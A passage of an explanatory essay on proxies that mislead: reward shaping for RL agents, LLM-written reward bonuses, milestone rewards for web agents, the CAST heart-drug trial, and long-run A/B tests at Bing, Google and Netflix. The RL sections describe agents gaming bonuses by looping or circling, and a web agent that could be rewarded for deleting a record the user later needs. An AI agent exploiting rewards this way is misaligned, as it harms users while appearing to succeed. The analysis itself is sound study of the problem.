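| 5 × 5 | None | 44% | 71% | 18.7% |
| 5 × 5 | Straight-line potential | 45% | 71% | 58.2% |
| 5 × 5 | Shortest-path potential | 79% | 89% | 43.0% |

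The shortest-path potential clearly helped, although one of the comparisons against agents with no bonus was borderline (p = 0.0499). Agents without a bonus soon learned to stay out of the lava, but they often failed to find the gap. In a sample of these runs, 88% of the episodes that ran out of time ended with the agent still on the near side. The shortest path leads through the gap, while a straight line usually leads into the lava. But calculating the shortest path requires a full map of the grid, and a designer who has such a map for a real hazard has already solved much of the problem.

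None of the 20 runs with the non-potential bonus, including ten on the wall map, learned the task. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns, and repeating this forever gives a discounted bonus of about 2, while reaching the goal gives at most 1. These agents also had the fewest early deaths, presumably because an agent that moves back and forth rarely walks into anything. Choosing a bonus by the safety figures alone would therefore have selected the only one that never worked.

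The straight-line potential more than doubled early deaths, even though it has the form the theorem requires. The cause is the rule that terminal states must have zero potential. Lava is a terminal state, and the potential everywhere else on the grid is negative. Halfway along the path, the potential is −0.5, so a step into lava earns 0 − (−0.5) = +0.5, while the best possible step towards the goal earns about +0.12.

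Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses still total 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal. An agent that dies gets the rest of its bonus all at once, while one that reaches the goal gets it gradually. The reward for reaching the goal then makes surviving the better choice. But early in training, the agent has rarely reached the goal, so its value estimates don't yet include that reward, and it relies mostly on the +0.5.

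Khabibullaev and Dandekar used this algebra to predict the extra deaths. They didn't preregister a test of death rates, but the increase with the small view is large, at 39 percentage points (95% interval 30 to 48). The shortest-path potential has the same flaw and also raised early deaths, but by less, which may be because it draws agents towards the gap.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried to make the cells beside the lava less attractive by lowering their potential by about 0.12. Early deaths were 56.3%, compared with 53.3% before, and the agents learned no faster. The change was unlikely to work because, under the formula, lowering a cell's potential raises the bonus for leaving it, including the bonus for stepping into the lava, which rose by about 0.12.

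Raising all the potentials looks more promising. If the designer adds 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, the potential halfway along the path is +0.5, and a step into lava brings a penalty of 0.5. The last step into the goal is then penalised too, so the potential must stay smaller than the goal reward. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) follows this rule, with potentials between 0 and 0.9 and a goal reward of 1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested such a shift only for a different problem on the wall map, where three of their ten shortest-path runs with the small view had got stuck in loops and never learned. After the shift, two of ten still failed to learn, and the cause is unknown. The arithmetic suggests the shift would help prevent deaths in lava, but this is untested.

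These results come from two tiny maps and one learning algorithm, so the exact figures won't carry over to other settings. But the +0.5 bonus follows from the formula, and a similar bonus will appear wherever potentials are negative and a disaster ends the episode. Deaths in a simulation waste only computing time, but a robot learning in a real building would need some other protection, such as a shield that blocks the dangerous step.

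Progress bonuses don't always speed up learning either. On the wall map with the small view, where agents without a bonus already did well, the straight-line potential made learning significantly slower. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a comparison of bonuses for a humanoid robot, found that potential-based bonuses sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping. It also found that they are much less sensitive to their size, which makes them easier to tune.

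### Language models as authors of the bonus

Designing a good bonus takes expertise and a lot of trial and error, so researchers have started using large language models to do it. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, write bonuses as code for agents in similar grid worlds. In one task, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Agents succeeded in 2.3% of episodes without a bonus and 58.3% on average with a bonus that the model wrote in a single attempt. The standard deviation was 47 percentage points, so some of the bonuses worked very well and others hardly at all.

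One poorly designed progress bonus gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. Fifty steps added up to 1, about as much as the reward for reaching the goal, so the agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. An agent learning to ride a bicycle had shown the same problem 28 years earlier.

Wang, Tang and colleagues point out that nothing forces the model's code into the potential-based form, so it lacks that form's guarantee. They rely on testing instead. After a short training run, a program checks for warning signs, such as high reward with little success, and the language model revises its code. With up to three rounds of revision, success rose to 97.6%. On a small lava map, however, agents with a revised bonus reached 54.4% success, compared with 64.4% for agents with no bonus. Much of the improvement may come from better instructions. When the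 model got the same task description and advice about common mistakes from the start, the advantage of revising was inconsistent. None of six comparisons, across three language models and two tasks, was significant after correction for multiple tests.

Testing can catch a bad bonus only if the true outcome shows up during the test. Whether an agent reaches its goal is known by the end of the episode. But if a bonus caused harm that appeared long after training, 500 test episodes would not reveal it.

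### Milestones for agents that use websites

Language models can also receive progress bonuses. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, trained models to carry out tasks on websites, where the ordinary reward depends only on success or failure after many clicks. Their method, MiRA, uses a larger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to split each task into milestones. A separate network learns to predict how far along the agent is, and the agent gets a bonus when the prediction rises.

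On WebArena-Lite, a standard set of web tasks, MiRA raised the success rate of the open model Gemma 3 12B from 6.4% to 43.0%. The 6.4% was measured before any of MiRA's training, so the gain overstates what the milestones contributed. WebRL, an earlier system that also used RL, is a closer comparison and reached 38.4%.

Wang, Gooding and colleagues acknowledge abandoning the theorem's strict conditions. Exact potentials are rarely practical for something as complicated as a website, and they think a learned estimate of progress is still worth having. They also write that treating milestones as an extra reward guarantees there will be no bias against the real goal, but this doesn't follow without those conditions.

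The paper's own check of the milestones allows for such a bias. About 21% of attempts that completed every milestone still failed the task, and about 40% of successful attempts skipped at least one, so the bonus could discourage a good shortcut. The bonus also doesn't prevent damage that the final check overlooks. If an agent finishes a task by deleting a record that the user will need next month, both the check and the milestones may reward it, and the milestones help it learn this behavior sooner.

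### Keeping the guarantee when the scores are wrong

Some researchers want to use a language model's judgement without having to trust it. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model's progress score, between 0 and 1, as the potential. They conclude that the best policy stays the same however wrong the scores are, so a bad score can only slow learning.

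The bonuses in this system don't quite cancel. An agent's score depends on its current subgoal as well as its state, and each bonus is the new state's score minus the old state's score, both measured against the old subgoal. Suppose an agent picks up a key. Its score for "pick up the key" rises to 1, and the system moves on to "open the door", for which the agent scores 0.2. The next bonus subtracts 0.2 instead of the 1 needed to cancel the previous bonus, which leaves the agent about 0.8 ahead. Similar remainders can appear whenever the subgoal changes, so the total depends on the route. Scoring the new state by the new subgoal would fix this.

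The paper's numerical check also omits the rule about terminal states. It uses a three-state task with γ = 0.9, in which the agent can either walk to the end for a reward of 1 or stay at the start and lose 0.1 per step. For a potential of 1 everywhere, the paper gives the best policy a return of 0.71, which is correct only if the final state keeps its potential of 1. The best policy remained best under all four potentials in the check. However, with a potential of −5 for the final state and 0 for the others, the same calculation gives a return of −3.15 for walking to the end, which is worse than the −1 for staying at the start forever.

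Hounwanou and colleagues turned the bonus off in their only training experiment because querying the language model at every step would have taken weeks on their hardware. So it's unknown how much either problem matters in practice.

Müller and Kudenko do set the terminal potential to zero, and they trained agents with the bonus. They showed pairs of pictures of a simulated robot arm to small vision-language models, which take images and text as input, and asked which picture was closer to the goal. The models weren't very good at this, answering correctly between 48% and 75% of the time, depending on the task. Always choosing the same side would score 49.5%. One model chose the second picture at least 80% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders.

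The score from a network trained on these answers then served as the potential for the bonus. Agents with this bonus learned faster than agents with only the task reward, although the gain was slight where the answers were no better than chance. Müller and Kudenko also tested an earlier method that adds the network's score directly to the reward. It did about as well on two of the five main tasks, but on the other three it interfered with learning, and agents could settle on poor policies.

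They also tried labels that were always wrong, so that the bonus rewarded the arm for moving away from the goal. These agents did worse at first than agents with no bonus, but they still learned the task and eventually did better, perhaps because even a misleading bonus makes an agent explore. This is about as much protection against unreliable labels as anyone could ask for, but it depends on the task reward being right, since the agents fell back on it.

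The potential in this experiment kept changing because the network was learning alongside the agent. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of such methods, notes that the classical guarantee applies to a fixed potential. It may not hold in modern training systems, which reuse old experience and rescale rewards during training. Müller and Kudenko rely on a later extension of the theorem to changing potentials, and they recalculate the bonuses on all stored experience whenever the network changes. Without this step, the agent would learn from a mixture of old and new potentials, and the bonuses would no longer cancel.

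## Heart-rhythm drugs that improved the early signal and raised deaths

Doctors also have to act on early signals, and no theorem guarantees that a bad signal's errors will cancel out. When a drug trial relies on a proxy that changes within days or weeks, such as blood pressure, researchers call the proxy a surrogate endpoint. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested drugs that greatly improved one surrogate endpoint and found that they more than doubled the death rate.

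### Why extra heartbeats looked dangerous

A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle. Many survivors then have extra heartbeats that come too early and start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients often don't notice these beats, but a portable recorder can count them.

Bigger, Weld and Rolnitzky (1982), in *Which postinfarction ventricular arrhythmias should be treated?*, recorded the heartbeats of 430 heart-attack survivors for 24 hours and followed them for at least a year. About a quarter had ten or more extra beats an hour, and they were 2.6 times as likely as the rest to die within the year. These patients also tended to have weaker hearts, but frequent extra beats still predicted death after the analysis adjusted for other risk factors.

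A plausible mechanism also linked extra beats to sudden death. The heart muscle recharges electrically after each beat, and an extra beat at the wrong moment during recharging can set off ventricular fibrillation, an uncoordinated quivering that pumps no blood. *Pathogenesis of an unexpected sudden death* (Hinkle, Argyros and colleagues, 1977) describes a 61-year-old man who died while wearing a recorder, which captured this sequence. However, he had been having early extra beats for at least four years, during which his heart disease had become much worse. The extra beat triggered his death, but it might have been harmless in a healthier heart.

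The prediction also seemed to hold only for the first six months after a heart attack. Mukharji, Rude and colleagues (1984), in *Risk factors for sudden death after acute myocardial infarction*, followed 533 survivors for up to two years. Of those with both frequent extra beats and a weak left ventricle, 18% died suddenly, 11 times the rate among patients with neither. But when the researchers reassessed 280 survivors six months after the heart attack, neither sign still predicted sudden death. Only 1.4% died suddenly after that, so there may have been too few deaths to see a difference.

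### Treating the signal

Bigger and his colleagues thought drugs could control about 90% of these arrhythmias, but warned that no definitive trial had shown whether controlling them would save lives. According to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*, a 1983 systematic review of the existing trials found no evidence that it did.

The CAST registry entry, as reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, lists several reasons not to take the review as final. Most of the earlier trials were small and hadn't selected patients with frequent extra beats, and some may have used the wrong drugs or doses. Beta-blockers, which suppress some arrhythmias, had reduced deaths, but they also affect the heart in several other ways.

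Two newer drugs, flecainide and encainide, reached the American market in 1986 and 1987. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved them for life-threatening arrhythmias, and for milder ones with symptoms if the doctor judged the benefit worth the risk. In the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the cardiologist Maloney (1989) says the manufacturers marketed both drugs vigorously, with advertisements that played down their ability to cause arrhythmias. By April 1989, about 200,000 people were taking them. FDA officials believed most of these patients had arrhythmias that weren't life-threatening, according to the Los Angeles Times article *2 Heart Drugs Are Withdrawn After Death Rate Rises*.

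### How the trial chose its patients

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began with a pilot study of 500 patients. The pilot showed that drugs could suppress the extra beats for a year, but it was too small to detect an effect on deaths. The full trial began in 1987, with plans to randomise 4,400 patients.

The trial enrolled patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Their ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the ventricle that each beat pumps out, also had to be reduced, to 55% or less in the first 90 days after the heart attack and 40% or less after that. The trial excluded people whose arrhythmias made them faint, since they might need treatment in any case.

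Before randomisation, every patient tried one or more of three drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the institute's description, patients could continue only if they tolerated a drug and it cut their extra beats by at least 80% and runs of such beats by at least 90%. Of the 2,309 people who started this phase, 1,727 (75%) qualified. The trial then randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

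This design favored the drugs, because everyone in the comparison had already responded well to treatment and people who reacted badly in the first days had dropped out. If suppressing extra beats saves lives, it should have done so in these patients.

### What happened to them

In April 1989, an independent safety board reviewed the deaths so far. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The institute stopped that part of the trial. Bigger, who had asked for such a trial in 1982 and by then chaired its steering committee, told reporters he was "truly stunned and shocked".

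Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, give the final count for the two drugs after an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

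The difference is 4.8 percentage points, or one extra death for every 21 people treated. Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

Fainting, non-fatal arrhythmias, heart failure, angina and non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so none of these milder events gave warning of the extra deaths. But 11 patients on the drugs died of a new heart attack with shock (a collapse of the circulation), compared with three on placebo. This suggests that the drugs made new heart attacks more lethal without making them more common. The 1991 report calls the mechanism unknown. A later review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, attributes the deaths to scarred heart muscle and poor blood supply, which would fit the deaths from shock.

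Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, note that the death rate from arrhythmia in the placebo group was unusually low, about the same as in earlier trials of heart-attack survivors who had no ventricular arrhythmia. If this was luck, the trial exaggerated the harm. But even if the true death rate on placebo had been twice as high, at 7%, the drugs would still not have looked beneficial. The selection of patients may also explain the low rate, because patients whose extra beats respond to a drug may have healthier hearts. In that case, doctors who compared patients whose extra beats went away with patients whose extra beats persisted would have credited the drugs with a difference that existed before treatment.

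Pratt and Moye also note that the companies' records covered more than 3,000 earlier patients and showed no sign of such a serious danger. Extra deaths are hard to notice without a placebo group, because each death looks like the result of the heart disease. A cardiologist who treated 20 such patients for ten months would see about one extra death on average, in a group where some deaths were likely anyway.

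The institute continued with moricizine in a second trial, CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes the main changes from the first trial, including sicker patients and a placebo group from the first dose. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it. The original trial couldn't have detected this difference because every patient took a drug during its first phase, so it may also have missed some early deaths from encainide and flecainide.

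### How many people did the drugs kill?

*Testing Treatments* cites an estimate that drugs of this kind killed tens of thousands of Americans a year in the late 1980s. *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997) disputes this. The researchers found that the death rate from coronary disease fell steadily from 1982 to 1991, with no rise when the two drugs were introduced and no extra drop when sales of these drugs fell by 75% after the trial. They calculated that even 6,000 extra deaths a year would have been visible.

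Tens of thousands of deaths is certainly too many for encainide and flecainide alone. If all 200,000 users had faced the same added risk as the patients in CAST, about 12,000 more people would have died each year, and many users, unlike those patients, had never had a heart attack. But Anderson and colleagues can't rule out a large toll from the whole class of drugs. Their figures show that total sales of the class didn't rise when the new drugs arrived, so the new drugs mostly replaced older ones. If the older drugs were just as dangerous, switching from them to the new ones would not have changed the death rate.

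### Prentice's criterion

A surrogate endpoint has to do more than predict the true outcome. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test. A trial of the surrogate should give the right answer to whether the treatment affects the true outcome. His main condition for this is

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

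Once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment the patient received should not change our estimate of the risk. In causal terms, the treatment must affect the true outcome only through the surrogate.

Extra heartbeats were an unreliable proxy for the risk of death in CAST. Patients on the drugs had fewer extra beats than patients on placebo but died more often. Since nobody thinks having fewer extra beats is itself dangerous, the drugs must have caused the additional deaths in some other way.

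A correlation between extra heartbeats and deaths can't reveal whether a drug also affects deaths in another way. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients die without treatment. A drug suppresses their extra beats, which prevents 10 deaths, but it also disturbs the heart in another way, which causes 40. The signal improves, yet deaths rise from 50 to 80 per 1,000. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

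Even when the drug raises deaths, patients with fewer extra beats may still live longer than those with more, both within the drug group and within the placebo group. Only a comparison between the two groups shows the harm.

VanderWeele's *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates* (2013) describes two other ways for the paradox to arise. First, a third factor may cause both the signal and the harm. A scar in the heart muscle can produce extra beats and also make fibrillation more likely, and a drug that stops the beats does not remove the scar. Second, the drug may improve the signal in people whose risk does not depend on it, for example by suppressing harmless extra beats in most patients while provoking dangerous ones in a few. In either case, even a small harmful effect can outweigh the benefit expected from the improved signal.

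Prentice's condition is hard to use in advance, because checking it requires data on the true outcome, and by then researchers already know how the drug affects that outcome. Even if the condition holds for one drug, it may not hold for the next, which may have different side effects. Researchers can also detect a violation from trial data more easily than they can prove that there isn't one.

Later heart trials showed that death from arrhythmia can itself be a poor surrogate for death from any cause. Pavia and Wilkoff, in *Preventing sudden death in coronary cardiomyopathy*, summarise a European trial in which the drug amiodarone reduced deaths from arrhythmia by 35% among 1,486 heart-attack survivors, but total deaths were the same in both groups. Implantable defibrillators leave ordinary extra beats alone and deliver a shock only when they detect a dangerous rhythm. In a randomised trial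 called MADIT, they cut total deaths by more than half compared with conventional treatment, which was mostly amiodarone.

### Surrogates that have held up

Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, has a much better record as a surrogate. Hammer, Squires and colleagues (1997), in *A Controlled Trial of Two Nucleoside Analogues plus Indinavir*, randomly assigned 1,156 patients to two HIV drugs or to the same two plus a third, indinavir. Adding indinavir lowered viral load much further, and 6% of the patients who took it developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of the others.

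A single trial can't validate a surrogate for other drugs. The HIV Surrogate Marker Collaborative Group (2000) therefore pooled 16 randomised trials. Patients whose viral load fell further after 24 weeks of treatment were less likely to develop AIDS or die. The group still called the marker imperfect, because two pairs of treatments could differ by the same amount in viral load but not in disease.

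CD4 count, another HIV measurement, did worse as a surrogate. CD4 cells are the immune cells that HIV destroys, and a low count predicts AIDS. The Concorde trial (1994) assigned people with HIV but no symptoms to take the drug zidovudine either immediately or only once they became ill. Immediate treatment raised CD4 counts, but after three years 92% of the immediate group were alive, compared with 94% of the deferred group. Viral load may be the better surrogate because it measures the cause of the disease rather than one of its effects.

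There is even more evidence for blood pressure and stroke. *Blood pressure lowering for prevention of cardiovascular disease and death* (Ettehad, Emdin and colleagues, 2016) combined 123 trials with about 614,000 participants. For every 10 mmHg that treatment lowered systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings), strokes fell by 27% and deaths by 13%. The trials used several kinds of drug with different side effects, so some other effect of the drugs is unlikely to explain the benefit.

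Extra heartbeats predicted which patients would die. The evidence for blood pressure as a surrogate is more convincing because it directly tests what a regulator needs to know. Across many randomised trials, the size of a treatment's effect on blood pressure predicts the size of its effect on strokes.

Even blood pressure is a less reliable proxy for some outcomes and drugs. Researchers stopped the doxazosin part of the American ALLHAT trial in 2000 because patients taking the drug developed heart failure about twice as often as patients taking an older diuretic. The doxazosin patients' systolic pressure was only 2 or 3 mmHg higher, too small a difference to explain the additional heart failure.

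### The record of accelerated approval

Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. In recent years, most of these approvals have gone to cancer drugs, often because they shrank tumours.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined accelerated approvals between 2013 and 2023, counting each use of a drug against a particular cancer separately. Of the 46 uses with more than five years of follow-up, 20 (43%) had shown longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, at least nine of them without that evidence. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still undecided.

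The success rate of accelerated approval depends heavily on what counts as success. In an FDA review of the programme's first 25 years, Beaver, Howie and colleagues (2018) reported that 51 of 93 cancer uses (55%) had met the requirement for confirmation. Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim (2019), in *Assessment of the Clinical Benefit of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, found that the drug had improved overall survival in a confirmatory trial for only 19 (20%) of the same 93. Many of the others had been confirmed with a different surrogate, or with the same one again.

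Figures of 20% and 43% are too low to treat a shrinking tumour as proof of a longer life. The remaining drugs may still work, because some trials hadn't finished, and patients in control groups often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which can hide a real effect on survival.

### When waiting also costs lives

The case for accepting a surrogate is strongest when people are dying for lack of treatment. Waiting for clinical outcomes can then sometimes do as much harm as relying on a misleading surrogate. The FDA approved indinavir in March 1996 because of its effects on viral load and CD4 counts, about a year before Hammer and colleagues' trial showed that it prevented AIDS and deaths. Over about nine months in that trial, one more patient developed AIDS or died for every 20 who went without the drug. Over about ten months in CAST, one more patient died for every 21 who took the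 drugs.

Suppose a drug has probability p of working. If it works, it lowers mortality by B during the years it would take to find out, and if it doesn't, it raises mortality by H. Early approval saves lives on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which means that p must be greater than H/(H + B).

For the CAST drugs, B was small. Only 2.2% of the patients on placebo died of arrhythmia, so a perfect drug could have lowered mortality by at most about 2.2 percentage points. Encainide and flecainide raised it by 4.8 points. Early use would therefore make sense only if the chance of success were above 69%. If a working drug would lower mortality by 5 points and the possible harm were the same, the threshold would be about 49%. Most ineffective drugs do far less harm than encainide and flecainide did, which lowers the threshold further, although H also includes side effects and the loss of a better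 treatment.

The inequality assumes that someone will find out whether the drug works. Early approval can make this harder, because patients who can get the drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial that may give them a placebo, and a company already earning money from the drug has less reason to run one. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require a confirmatory trial to be under way before granting accelerated approval. This keeps early access while limiting how long a mistake like the one CAST revealed could go unnoticed.

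## Online products and the long-run effects of short tests

Companies that run websites also use randomised trials, and the largest run more than 10,000 a year. In an A/B test, the company gives one group of users a changed version of the product and compares them with a group that keeps the old version, usually within a couple of weeks. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave one group very poor search results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the bug looked like a large improvement by those measures.

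People who couldn't find what they wanted had to search again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked relevant next to the bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere. A later experiment supports their prediction that users would leave. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, describes how Bing made its results worse on purpose. Users put more effort into rewording their queries, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

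### Why count sessions instead of queries?

Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries in a month into three parts:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a stretch of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose someone has ten sessions a month and makes two queries in each, for a total of 20. If worse results lead them to make 2.3 queries per session, the total rises to 23. If they later cut back to eight sessions a month, it falls to 18.4. A two-week test would probably detect the initial increase but not the later drop.

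Queries per session is hard to interpret, because a low number can mean that people found the answer quickly or that they gave up. Sessions per user is easier to interpret, since satisfied people tend to come back. The number of users can't serve as a measure, because the experimenters decide how many people go into each group. Kohavi and colleagues assume that a better search engine will attract more users.

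They therefore recommend trying to increase sessions per user, and raising revenue only in ways that don't reduce that number. *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter of a textbook on such experiments, describes Bing's actual criterion as a weighted combination of revenue, sessions per user and several other measures. Using such a combination requires some way to choose the weights.

### How Google measured ads blindness

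Google had a similar problem with the number of ads on its results page. Showing more ads brings in more money at first, but people who see a lot of bad ads may learn to ignore them, which Google calls ads blindness. Suppose a company shows 10% more ads and users eventually become 12% less likely to click on each one. Clicks rise by 10% at first, but end up about 3% below where they started, since 1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968.

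Running the test for longer doesn't separate the immediate effect from the learned one. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that the immediate effect is often much larger and varies with the season and with other updates to the system. They found it basically impossible to remove this variation with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

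Their first solution was to show both groups the same page after the test. Any remaining difference between the groups must come from what users saw during the test. This works well, but the effect can't be measured until the test ends, which can take months.

Their second solution gives results while the test is still running. One group of browsers, which Google recognises by their cookies, gets the new page for the whole test. Each day, a fresh random sample of other browsers gets it for that day only. On any day both groups see the same page, but only users in the first group have had time to learn from it. If the long-exposed group clicks on 4.8% of ads and the fresh group on 5.0%, the longer exposure has made users about 4% less likely to click.

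Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the ads system like this. Users' willingness to click moved towards a new level in each case, roughly along an exponential curve:

change after t days = L × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here L is the final change and τ sets how fast the change approaches it, which was about the same for all ten. If τ were 60 days, for example, a two-week test would measure only 21% of the final change, and a three-month study 78%.

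They then built a second model to predict the final change from early measurements. According to *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the paper on this work, the main driver is the quality of the ads people have already seen or clicked, including the quality of the pages the ads lead to. The model had very little training data, because each data point was a study that usually took three months. Several studies also tested similar changes, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore kept the model simple.

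### What Google changed

In 2011 Google changed the formula that ranks ads to take account of their long-term effect on users. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Slides from Google (2023), an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against the company, give the basic formula for the value of showing an ad:

value = bid × predicted click rate − β

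β is a penalty for making users more blind to ads. It serves the same purpose as the pump owner's charge for running the pump hard, but Google estimates it from long experiments.

The slides also describe Melting Pot, a set of changes that sharply reduced the number of ads. Revenue per search fell a lot at first but recovered after several weeks, and total revenue recovered after several months. An ordinary two-week test would have rejected these changes. However, Google reduced the ads by raising the minimum that an ad must be worth before it appears, which also raises what advertisers pay. Some of the recovery may therefore have come from higher prices instead of happier users.

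The method can also miss users who leave. People who stop searching are no longer counted in the click rate, so it may look fine while the number of users falls. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) addresses streaming services, where losing subscribers is extremely costly and tests usually cover only a limited period.

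Google's result may not apply to every service with ads. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis studied a group of Facebook users who had seen no ads for a long period and found no significant difference in how much they valued Facebook. Both results can be true, since people can learn to ignore ads and still like the service. But other companies have reason to run their own long experiments before they copy Google's numbers.

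### The surrogate index

In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) developed a general method, first circulated in 2019, for predicting late outcomes. It combines historical data with data from an experiment. The historical data contain early measurements S, background characteristics X and the late outcome Y, but not who got the treatment. The experimental data contain the treatment, S and X, but Y isn't known yet.

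The first step is to use the historical data to predict the late outcome:

μ(s, x) = the average of Y among people with S = s and X = x

This prediction is the surrogate index. The second step is to calculate it for everyone in the experiment and compare the groups:

estimated long-run effect = average μ in the treated group − average μ in the control group

With a linear model, the estimated long-run effect is the sum of the effects on each early measurement, each multiplied by its weight. For example, suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In old school records, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra maths point and 1 percentage point higher for each extra reading point. The estimated effect on graduation is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

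The method needs three assumptions. The first is that, among people with the same background characteristics, treatment in the experiment doesn't depend on anything else that affects the results, which randomisation ensures. The second is Prentice's criterion, that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measurements. Using several measurements makes this more plausible, because together they can cover more of the ways a treatment works. The third, comparability, is that the same early results predict the same late outcome in both data sets. Researchers can't test the second assumption with these two data sets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

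Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian job-training programme that had run randomised trials at four sites and followed people for 36 quarters. They set aside the late outcomes from one site, Riverside, and tried to predict them using the other three sites, Los Angeles, San Diego and Alameda, as historical data, ignoring who had received training there. With six quarters of early results, their estimate was close to the programme's true effect on employment over nine years. Its standard error was also 35% smaller than with the actual outcomes, a reduction that would normally require about 2.4 times as many people.

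This is a success, although Athey and colleagues already had the long-run results when they concluded that six quarters were enough. An official with only six quarters of data on a new programme wouldn't know whether to wait for the tenth. To give researchers some basis for this choice, Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have worked in several studies. The sites were also all in California. A World Bank blog post raises the question of whether one could combine a training experiment in Guatemala with employment records from Mexico, where the link between early and late employment may be different.

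### Two hundred tests at Netflix

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested a simple version of the method on past Netflix experiments covering 1,098 changes to the company's recommendation algorithms. They used the first 14 days of a measurement to predict its average over 63 days, and the prediction led to the same conclusion as the actual average about 95% of the time. If Netflix had launched every change with a significantly positive prediction, 79% of those launches would have had significantly positive results at 63 days. It would have launched 65% of all the changes with such results, and none whose results were significantly harmful.

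The 95% agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds. About 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so always guessing "no clear effect" would be right about 79% of the time. The rate also doesn't quite fit the paper's other figures. About 86.5% of the predictions were not significant, so predictions and results could have agreed in at most about 92.5% of cases. And the 63-day average includes the 14 days used to predict it, which make up 22% of the period.

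Zhang and colleagues argue that the faster tests are still worthwhile. A company that finds only 65% of the good changes has to run about 53% more tests to get the same benefit, but two-week tests let it run up to four times as many. The argument is good if bad launches do little damage and the company can reverse them. It is weaker for harms that take more than 63 days to appear, because Netflix's check would count a change that causes such a harm as a success.

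### How common are reversals?

Most of the experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought changes rarely looked good early and turned out badly, or the reverse. They also found it was often hard to improve on a simple predictor, the early value of the outcome itself, such as first-week activity for predicting later activity. Even the paper on the Bing bug notes that Microsoft couldn't find an experiment in which a significant result had later reversed and become significant in the opposite direction.

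The exceptions mostly involve prices, content quality, and games that push users too hard to spend money. When YouTube ranked trashy videos lower, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but more than a comparison group after three months. For a random group of users, Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of ads. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts displayed, but after two years they were less active.

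The experts may be right that such cases get too much attention because they are interesting. But companies usually stop a test early if it looks very good or very bad, and few tests run for a year, so there is little systematic evidence either way. Companies also measure long-run outcomes in business terms, so they count someone who keeps using an app as a success even if that person wishes they spent less time on it.

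### Finding the right weights

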